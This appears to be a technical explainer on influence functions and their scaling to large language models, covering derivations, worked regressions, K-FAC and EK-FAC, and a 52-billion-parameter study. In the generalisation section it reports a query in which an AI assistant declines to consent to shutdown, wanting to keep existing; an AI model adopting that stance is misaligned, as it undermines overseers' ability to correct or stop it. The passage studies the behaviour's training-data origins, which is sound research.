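# Influence functions for large neural networks: how attribution to single training examples was made scalable

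## What an influence function estimates and why large networks make it hard to compute

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples carried slightly more or less weight. It is one form of training data attribution, which scores each training example by its effect on a chosen model output. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled examples, detect data planted by an attacker, and look for the documents that influenced a language model's answer. The formula contains the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it requires a separate gradient for every training example. Direct calculation is infeasible with billions of parameters, so much of the research on influence functions concerns ways to avoid it.

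Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel published the influence function in 1974, and around 1980 Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed related checks for regression models, some with as few as 10 parameters fitted to 24 data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to neural networks, and most later work starts from that version.

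### The formula and its derivation

Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z. For N training examples the average is

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and θ̂ stands for the parameters that minimise it. The derivation needs three further objects. The per-example gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is a vector with one entry per parameter, each entry giving the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter rises. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J; it has a row and a column for every parameter and records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The query f(θ) is the model output that someone wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a given answer.

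The most direct way to measure the effect of z on the query is leave-one-out retraining: delete z, train again on the other N − 1 examples, and take the difference in f. That costs a full training run for every example. The influence function replaces the deletion with a derivative. Add a small extra weight ε on z to the training objective and let the optimum move with it:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

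Setting ε = −1/N deletes z, and ε = +1/N adds a second copy of it. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, so for every small ε

∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, or

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

(The implicit function theorem guarantees that the optimum moves smoothly with ε, provided that H has an inverse.) The chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a movement of the query:

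influence of z on f = df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The influence of z on f is minus the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Multiplying it by −1/N gives the predicted effect of deleting z. A positive influence means that more weight on z increases f, which makes the answer more likely if f is a log-probability but is harmful if f is a loss.

The inverse Hessian in this expression accounts for how strongly the other training points constrain the model, which Koh and Liang call their "resistance". An example moves the parameters a long way if its gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain. They tested the term's importance on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, but many of those images proved harmful once it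 was included.

### A regression with three points

An example that can be worked by hand shows how good the estimate is. The model is the line y = θx, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with the loss ½(y − θx)² on each. The optimal θ is Σxy / Σx² = 29/14, or about 2.071.

Deleting the third point and refitting to the other two gives θ = 8/5 = 1.6, an exact change of −0.471. For the influence estimate, the residual at the third point is 7 − 3 × 29/14 = 11/14, so the gradient of its loss is −3 × 11/14 = −33/14. The Hessian of the average loss is 14/3. With ε = −1/3, the predicted change is −(3/14) × (−33/14) × (−1/3) = −33/196, or −0.168. The estimate has the right sign but is only about a third the size of the exact change.

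The error arises because the formula divides by the curvature of the full dataset, in which the squares of x sum to 14. The third point contributes 9 of that 14, so removing it leaves only 5. Statisticians call a point's share of this sum its leverage, which here is 9/14. Dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage gives −0.168 ÷ (5/14) = −0.471, which is exact.

| Deleted point | Leverage | Influence estimate of the change in θ | Actual change in θ |
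|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.071 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| (2, 3) | 0.286 | +0.163 | +0.229 |
| (3, 7) | 0.643 | −0.168 | −0.471 |

A first-order estimate is therefore accurate when the rest of the data outweighs an example, but too small when the example largely determines its own fit. It can also hide differences between examples. The estimated influence of the second and third points is about equal, but the third actually has twice as much influence. In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so they are negligible on average with ten parameters and a million examples, but not with as many parameters as examples.

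The correction is one Newton step (a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation) using the Hessian of the remaining data. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but only approximate for other losses. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) applied it to each example separately and summed the results over groups. On five classification tasks in images, text and audio, they fitted logistic regressions to fixed features, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, and refitted. The plain estimate typically underestimated the true effect, while the rescaled one tracked it closely. On a task with 2,048 features and only 1,800 images, the plain estimate became accurate only under strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large parameters). Leverage takes little computation for these models but is harder to compute for a deep network, and most large-scale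 methods omit the correction.

### Three assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a unique optimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian is invertible at that optimum. A large neural network usually violates all three assumptions.

A large network has many parameter settings with equally low loss, and which of them a training run finds depends on where the run began. The derivation also differentiates an equation that sets the gradient of the average loss to zero at the final parameters, and this equation does not hold when engineers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. The Hessian at such a point tends to have zero or negative eigenvalues, each of which is the curvature along one direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse, and if one is negative, the inverse moves the parameters toward higher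 loss along that direction.

Koh and Liang addressed these problems with damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue. They tested the method on a convolutional network that had 2,616 parameters and had not converged. When they retrained it without each of the 100 most influential images in turn, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

That result did not carry over to larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with retraining on increasingly large networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements that allows networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and retrained effects was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network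 from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, a poor approximation of its inverse does not explain these drops.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the linear correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 for a convolutional network of 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. On the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, it stayed below 0.15 for both test images tried. The pattern is uneven, though. On the CIFAR-10 image set, one 13-layer network did better without weight decay (0.79) than with it (0.67). On the small MNIST network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the test image.

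Part of the problem is how the estimates are tested. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes with nothing removed, and the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. The effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million would be hard to detect against a change that large. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also examines the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate the estimates. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, by contrast, accepts that the estimates predict retraining poorly and looks for the cause in five assumptions behind the method.

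### What the estimate approximates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave the most consequential reply. They split the distance between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, because retraining from a random start ends at a different optimum from retraining that starts at the trained parameters, and the formula describes only the latter;
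- the proximity gap, because damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters;
- the non-convergence gap, because retraining an unfinished model also trains it for longer;
- the linearisation error, from replacing a curved response with a straight line;
- the solver error, from computing the inverse only approximately.

Each of the three gaps is a difference between two well-defined quantities, and only linearisation and solver error are mistakes in the ordinary sense. Bae and colleagues measured all five sources of discrepancy as distances between the networks' outputs, on tasks from regression and image classification to a two-layer language model. The three gaps made up most of the total, and in the language model non-convergence contributed most, which fits the drift that Basu and colleagues had seen on ImageNet.

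If the gaps are legitimate differences, it should be possible to write down the quantity that the damped formula does approximate. Bae and colleagues called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the final parameters, converged or not, and let hᵢ(θ) be the network's output on training example i. The PBRF is the path that the parameters follow, as ε varies, when they minimise

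(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(hᵢ(θ), hᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The middle term is the familiar reweighting of one example, and the last penalises distance from the trained parameters. The first term takes the place of the training loss. It uses the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ(h, hˢ) = Lᵢ(h) − Lᵢ(hˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(hˢ)ᵀ(h − hˢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the network's output. The divergence is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, it is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. For those two losses it has the same effect as training on the model's own predictions in place of the original labels. The PBRF therefore describes what happens when the model adjusts to a new weight on z while keeping its other predictions, and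 its parameters, close to where they were.

All three assumptions now hold by construction, at least near θˢ. With ε at zero, every term is smallest at θˢ, so θˢ is an exact optimum even if training stopped early. Repeating the derivation gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

and for a query f

influence of z on f = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

Here I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix,

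G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ,

in which Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ is the small matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has a further part, from the curvature of the network itself. In the PBRF the gradient of the divergence is zero at θˢ, and that part drops out. What remains has no negative eigenvalues, and with λ added to each of them the inverse always exists. Researchers had been using the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping as practical repairs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the resulting formula is nonetheless exact, as the influence of z on this different object.

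Damping changes the influence scores as well as keeping the computation numerically stable. Along a direction with curvature σ, the formula divides the gradient by σ + λ. Damping therefore has little effect where σ is much larger than λ, while directions with σ much smaller than λ all get about the same factor, 1/λ. If λ is very large, the score becomes approximately a scaled dot product of the two gradients, with almost no effect from curvature. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, point out that λ is hard to tune without a clear ground truth, and that too small a value can seriously reduce accuracy.

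To test the reinterpretation, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random MNIST training images, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three references. The table gives the linear correlations.

| Network | PBRF | Retraining from the trained parameters | Retraining from the original starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 | 0.22 | −0.55 |
| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.32 | −0.19 |
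| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | −0.28 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The contrast is large enough to be credible despite the small sample. Rank correlations show a similar pattern, and none exceeds 0.58 with either kind of retraining. With the PBRF, however, they are lower than the linear correlations for three of the five networks, and only 0.52 for LeNet, so a few large effects may account for much of the agreement there. The correlations with retraining are also lower than some that Basu and colleagues found, such as a linear correlation of 0.83 for LeNet on MNIST. They had tested the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. Estimates for ordinary images are harder to confirm, and in their own experiments the correlation fell sharply for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Basu and colleagues also reported that retraining from scratch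 and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results, but the results in the table are not similar.

The PBRF has since become a common reference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends it to groups of examples and evaluates estimates against it rather than against retraining. It is also convenient to compute, because it requires some further optimisation from the trained parameters but no new training run. Grosse, Bae and colleagues checked their own method against the PBRF in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), but said they had not examined how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of real interest. They expected it to miss large reorganisations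 inside a network, because it covers only the neighbourhood of the final parameters. A close match with the PBRF is evidence that the formula has been computed accurately, but only retraining can show whether the model would have behaved differently without the example.

### Scoring a method against retraining

Deleting single examples tests that poorly, since the effects are tiny and easily lost in the noise of training. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed deleting many examples at once. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), works as follows for one query.

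1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query output of each model.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the m predictions and the m recorded outputs.

The average over many queries is the method's LDS. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

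The three-point regression illustrates this, with θ itself as the query. By the influence estimates, including the first point contributes −0.005 to θ, the second −0.163 and the third +0.168. The summed scores for the three two-point subsets are therefore −0.168 for the first and second points, +0.005 for the second and third, and +0.163 for the first and third. Fitting the regression to these subsets gives slopes of 1.6, 2.08 and 2.3, respectively. The order agrees, so the LDS is 1. The estimate for the third point was wrong by a factor of nearly three, but this does not lower the LDS because it depends only on ranking, not scale.

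Step 3 assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' effects. Influence functions make the same assumption, since a first-order approximation in the example weights is by definition a sum. The assumption can fail badly. In the regression, deleting the second and third points separately changes θ by +0.229 and −0.471, which add up to −0.243, but deleting both together changes it by only −0.071. Summing the exact leave-one-out effects overstates the joint effect more than threefold. A low LDS can therefore mean that a method's scores are poor, or that the examples interact in ways that no additive score could express.

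Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable estimate. Training that many is affordable for small image classifiers and modest language models, but not for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Evidence about the largest models therefore has to come from cheaper tests or from smaller models, which may not resemble them.

### The two costs

Suppose we want the influence of every training example on one answer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments). The damped formula lets us first multiply the query gradient by the inverse of the damped curvature matrix. This step, called the inverse-curvature product, gives a single vector of 7 billion numbers. We then take the dot product of that vector with the gradient of each training example. The computationally demanding inverse is therefore needed only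 once per query, however many examples there are.

The dot products take little computation, but the gradients take a lot. By a common rule of thumb, computing gradients takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10²² operations for the whole training set. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 16 months. Grosse and colleagues point out that this is roughly as much computation as it took to train the model. A simple implementation repeats it for each new query. Saving the gradients for reuse would take an impractical amount of storage. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, and if the training set consists of 500 million sequences of 2,000 tokens, all the gradients together take up 7 exabytes, or 7 billion gigabytes.

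Computing the inverse-curvature product directly is even more demanding. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the general requirements for p parameters and n examples: on the order of np² operations to form the curvature matrix, p³ to invert it and p² numbers to store it. With 7 billion parameters, the matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and fills 98 exabytes. Inverting it takes about 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations, which would take the same processor about 11 million years.

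A laboratory with enough computing power to train the model could conceivably compute the gradients once, but no laboratory could compute the inverse of the matrix directly. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the matrix by using LiSSA, an iterative solver that needs only products of the matrix with a vector. However, LiSSA can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The alternative is to assume that the matrix has a structure simple enough to make it easy to invert.

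## Kronecker-factored curvature: K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's block of the curvature matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. Martens and Grosse (2015) developed it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training, which requires a new inverse every few steps. Influence functions require the inverse only at the final parameters, so computation time that would be a problem during training hardly matters. EK-FAC later improved the accuracy of the eigenvalues, and in 2023 researchers used it to apply influence functions to language models with tens of billions of parameters.

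### One layer under K-FAC

Take a layer with M inputs and P outputs. It multiplies a vector of input activations, a, by a P × M weight matrix W to give the outputs s = Wa, which then pass through a nonlinear function. (A bias fits the same scheme if we append a constant 1 to a.) Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to s. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ raises output i in proportion to input j, so the gradient for that weight is gᵢaⱼ. For the whole layer,

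∇W = g aᵀ.

This gradient is an outer product, so its M × P entries are determined by only M + P numbers. Each entry of the curvature matrix is an average of products of two gradient entries. For a pair of weights in this layer, it is the average of gᵢaⱼgᵢ′aⱼ′ over the training data. K-FAC simplifies this matrix with two assumptions.

The first is that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. Every entry that links two layers becomes zero, and the matrix falls apart into one block per layer, each of which we can invert separately. The second is that, within a layer, products of activations are statistically independent of products of output gradients. The average then splits in two:

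average of gᵢgᵢ′aⱼaⱼ′ ≈ (average of gᵢgᵢ′) × (average of aⱼaⱼ′).

The first factor is an entry of the P × P matrix S, the average of g gᵀ. The second is an entry of the M × M matrix A, the average of a aᵀ. The layer's block becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, a large matrix made by replacing each entry of A with that entry times the whole of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so we never have to write out the large matrix. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, we arrange the gradient as a P × M matrix V and compute

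S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

Neither assumption is true of real networks. Martens and Grosse called the second "a major approximation" that probably does not become exact under any realistic conditions. The error would vanish if activations and gradients followed a joint Gaussian distribution, but Martens and Grosse knew of no reason to expect this. On a small digit classifier, the approximation still reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix. The first assumption, which deletes the entries between layers, gave a poor approximation of the matrix in the same network but a reasonably good approximation of its inverse, which influence functions use.

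A small example shows how the second assumption can fail. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the data contain two equally common kinds of example. The first kind has activations (2, 0) and an average squared output gradient of 1. The second has activations (0, 1) and an average squared output gradient of 9. The exact curvature is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2 for the first weight and ½ × 1 × 9 = 4.5 for the second, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. K-FAC averages the activation products and squared gradients separately, so A has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, S is 5, and their product gives curvatures of 10 and 2.5. K-FAC therefore assigns the higher curvature to the wrong weight, with the first curvature five times its exact value and the second little more than half.

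### Labels sampled from the model

The previous section defined the Gauss-Newton matrix using the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, whereas K-FAC averages products of gradients. For squared error and cross-entropy, this average equals the Gauss-Newton matrix if we compute the gradients with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Machine learning researchers call the resulting average the Fisher information matrix.

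Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". The second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's output (the number it converts into this probability) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever answer is correct. The gradient is −0.1 if the label is "yes" and 0.9 if it is "no", so its square is either 0.01 or 0.81. Weighting these squares by the model's own probabilities gives the correct curvature, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Using only the label in the dataset gives either 0.01, which is nine times too small, or 0.81, which is nine times too large.

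Machine learning researchers call the version with dataset labels the "empirical Fisher". In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed that it does not generally capture curvature, and argued that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher rarely hold in practice. They also found that substituting it for the true Fisher is common, including in third-party implementations of K-FAC.

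The sampled labels affect only the curvature matrix. The query gradient and the training gradients in the influence formula keep their real labels. In a language model, the network still reads the true text as its input, but at each position we draw a token from its predictions and use that as the target. This is the correct procedure even though the targets can differ from the text that follows. Sampling also adds little computation, since Martens and Grosse found that a single additional backward pass with sampled labels gave a good estimate.

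### EK-FAC: measuring the eigenvalues

Each eigenvalue of a layer's block belongs to a direction in the layer's weight space, called an eigenvector. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S pairs one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. K-FAC therefore builds all MP eigenvalues from only M + P numbers. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC), which removes this restriction. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly.

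Let the columns of U be the eigenvectors of A, and the columns of R those of S. Expressed in these directions, a gradient ∇W becomes Rᵀ ∇W U. EK-FAC sets each eigenvalue to the average square of the corresponding entry,

Λᵢⱼ = average of [(Rᵀ ∇W U)ᵢⱼ]².

With labels from the model, the gradients average to zero, so Λᵢⱼ is the variance of the gradient along that direction. The inverse-curvature product for a gradient V then takes three steps:

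1. Rotate V into the eigenvector directions: V′ = Rᵀ V U.
2. Divide each entry V′ᵢⱼ by Λᵢⱼ + λ.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying it by R on the left and Uᵀ on the right.

The second step applies damping exactly as the influence formula requires. Damping is harder to include in the simple K-FAC inverse, because A ⊗ S + λI is a sum of two Kronecker products and its inverse does not split into an inverse of A and an inverse of S. Martens and Grosse instead added part of the damping to each factor, which introduces unwanted extra terms.

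In the two-input layer example, EK-FAC recovers the exact curvatures of 2 and 4.5, because K-FAC had the right eigenvectors and only its eigenvalues were wrong. With λ = 0.5, EK-FAC turns the gradient (1, 1) into (0.40, 0.20), while K-FAC turns it into (0.10, 0.33). The first weight would therefore matter more for the influence score under EK-FAC, and the second under K-FAC.

The eigenvectors are generally wrong as well. George and colleagues proved that, for the given eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues minimize the sum of squared errors over the matrix entries, so by this measure EK-FAC is never further from the exact block than K-FAC is. They added that this does not guarantee a better inverse-curvature product. Small eigenvalues contribute little to the error in the matrix but dominate its inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports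 that the correction does improve influence estimates in practice, and *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that it requires only one extra pass over the data. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls EK-FAC the de facto standard for K-FAC-based influence functions. Later methods also build on EK-FAC. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses its eigenvectors to compress training gradients.

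### Tokens and memory in a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. An MLP layer applies the same weights to every token in a sequence, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each of the T tokens:

∇W = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ.

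K-FAC's derivation assumed that each example's gradient for a layer is a single outer product, but the gradient for a sequence is a sum of T outer products, one per token. If the terms were independent, the variance of the sum would be T times that of one term, and if they were identical it would be T² times. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the two differ by a factor of 512. Rescaling the whole matrix cannot correct for this, because the correlation between tokens probably varies with the direction in parameter space. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, while directions related to a document's topic stay correlated over long stretches.

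The solution uses the two stages of EK-FAC. The first stage estimates A and S as though the tokens were independent, and computes their eigenvectors. The second measures the eigenvalues with the exact gradient of each sequence, summed over its tokens, so the measured variances include the correlations between tokens. The method still misses correlations between different eigenvector directions, which could be large if the eigenvectors are poorly chosen.

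EK-FAC saves memory by storing three matrices for each layer instead of the exact curvature block. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million parameters, so its exact block has 4.5 quadrillion entries and takes up 9 petabytes at two bytes per entry. Inverting that block would take about 3 × 10²³ operations, or almost ten years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

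| Matrix | Size | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of A | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Eigenvectors of S | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268 million |
| Eigenvalues Λ | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67 million |
| Total | | 352 million |

The total is 5.25 times the number of parameters, or 0.7 gigabytes. In general, this ratio is M/P + P/M + 1, which is lowest for a square layer, at 3. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, or less than a second at the same speed.

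Five times the size of the weights is still a lot to store for a very large model, so for their largest one, Grosse and colleagues also split A and S into two diagonal blocks each and ignored the entries between the blocks. This halves the storage for the two factors. On a smaller model, where they could compare the results, the split slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

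Before 2023, the largest models researchers had studied with influence functions were image transformers with 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They treated only the MLP weights as adjustable and all other weights, including those in the attention layers, as fixed. MLP weights make up most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located much of its factual knowledge in them.

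They first compared three estimators with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the quantity that the damped formula approximates. The estimators were EK-FAC, the iterative solver LiSSA, and a dot product of gradients with no curvature matrix. The small-scale tests covered two regression datasets and three image datasets. For each of 10 test examples, they correlated the estimated influence of 500 random training examples with the PBRF. They then repeated the comparison on the 810-million-parameter language model, with five queries.

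EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did on every task, and both correlated better than the dot product. Over ten queries, EK-FAC was also at least ten times faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit its matrices, because LiSSA must solve a new problem for each query. One query was the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". Among 100,000 training sequences, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained related keywords such as "inflation", compared with 10 of the top 50 by dot product.

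No comparable check exists for the three larger models. On the language model, the PBRF was itself only an approximation, obtained with many optimisation steps. The results below mostly concern the 52-billion-parameter model, so they depend on EK-FAC staying accurate at more than 60 times the size of the model Grosse and colleagues tested it on.

### Findings on generalisation

For most queries, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. The scores were heavy-tailed, with a few sequences scoring far above the rest. The top 500 scores roughly followed a power law, in which the share of sequences above a given score falls as a fixed power of that score. A statistical test rejected this fit for two of eight queries. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence,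 depending on the query.

Even so, no single sequence came close to accounting for an answer. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries in this analysis, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The answers seem to draw on a great many documents. They were not usually copied from the training data, but famous quotations were an exception. When the query was a well-known passage, the top sequences always contained that passage, so the method can detect at least obvious memorisation.

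In larger models, the most influential training sequences matched the query more abstractly. In one query, an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were about unrelated subjects. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they must leave, and the second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a question about selling hair clips, the smallest model's top sequences included a legal dispute over the clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's included worked arithmetic. Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences that influenced the original answers had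 almost no influence on the translated ones, but their influence grew with model size.

Grosse and colleagues filtered these examples. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and the researchers set most of them aside as spurious. They could not tell whether such sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. The filtered lists are therefore better evidence that abstract matches exist than of how common they are.

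The most surprising result was that influence depended on word order. The test used an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much influence various made-up training sentences would have on completing it with the name. Reworded sentences kept a high influence if the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence was much lower, and deleting the part about the presidency did not lower it further, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone. Similarly, for an English-to-Mandarin translation query, putting the Mandarin text before the English reduced the influence of the top sequences by a factor of ten or more in most cases, though in one printed example the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

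They propose that a transformer uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to form predictions. Training on a sentence that starts with the name updates the lower-layer representation of the name, but the query needs an update in the upper layers. The experiment measured influence scores without training a model on the reversed sentences. Full training might transfer knowledge between the two orders in ways that a local approximation cannot detect.

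### Influence by layer and by token

Because K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers separately, the total influence is a sum over layers. The gradient of a training sequence is also a sum over its tokens. If q is the query gradient and r the training gradient, the influence splits into one term for each layer ℓ and token t:

influence of z on f ≈ −Σ_ℓ Σ_t q_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ r_ℓ,t.

Influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly across the layers when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 sequences for each. But for individual types of query, it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. When Grosse and colleagues computed influence from only the middle third of the network, the top sequences tended to share a theme with the query, whereas the lower and upper thirds favoured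 sequences that shared words with it. These results are evidence against computing influence from the last layer only, a common shortcut in earlier research.

The split by token is harder to interpret. The gradient at one token depends on the tokens before it, through the activations, and on those after it, through the output gradients. This gradient also belongs to the prediction of the next token, so if predicting the name "George" matters, the word before it is highlighted. As alternatives, Grosse and colleagues estimated what would happen if one token stopped counting as a prediction target, or if its input vector were scaled down. For a query about the composition of water, the simple split highlighted the word "of", while the alternatives highlighted "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a target.

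Grosse and colleagues listed several limits of their study. It left out attention weights, searched only part of the training data, and used models much smaller than the largest of the time. The Gauss-Newton matrix cannot represent learning that requires several layers to change together. The study also examined only pretrained models, although many of its queries were answers from an assistant that had undergone further training.

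### Models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned

Most deployed language models are fine-tuned, meaning trained again on a smaller dataset, for example to make them follow instructions. The ordinary formula can be used to trace such a model's answer to its pretraining data, with the training gradients computed from the pretraining loss at the final parameters. This fails if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, because the pretraining loss is then undefined. It also ignores the path by which pretraining data affected the model.

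Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, link the two stages with a penalty. They treat the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft as the minimum of

J_ft(θ) + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

where J_ft is the fine-tuning loss, θ_pt are the pretrained parameters and μ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. If extra weight on a pretraining example z moves θ_pt slightly, θ_ft has to move as well to keep it zero, and differentiating gives

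dθ_ft/dε = μ (H_ft + μI)⁻¹ dθ_pt/dε.

The last factor is the ordinary influence of z on the pretrained parameters. With damped Gauss-Newton matrices in place of the Hessians, and μ absorbed into the damping of the first one, the influence of z on a query f is proportional to

−∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (G_ft + λ_ft I)⁻¹ (G_pt + λ_pt I)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

The constant μ is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. The formula needs two inverse-curvature products, one for each stage, and Bao and colleagues compute both with EK-FAC.

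The derivation requires fine-tuning to stay close to the pretrained parameters. In two pairs of open models, with about 560 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the fine-tuned weights differed from the pretrained weights by at most 8% of the pretrained weights' size. This makes a penalty on that distance plausible, but the actual fine-tuning did not include one, so the formula describes an idealised process.

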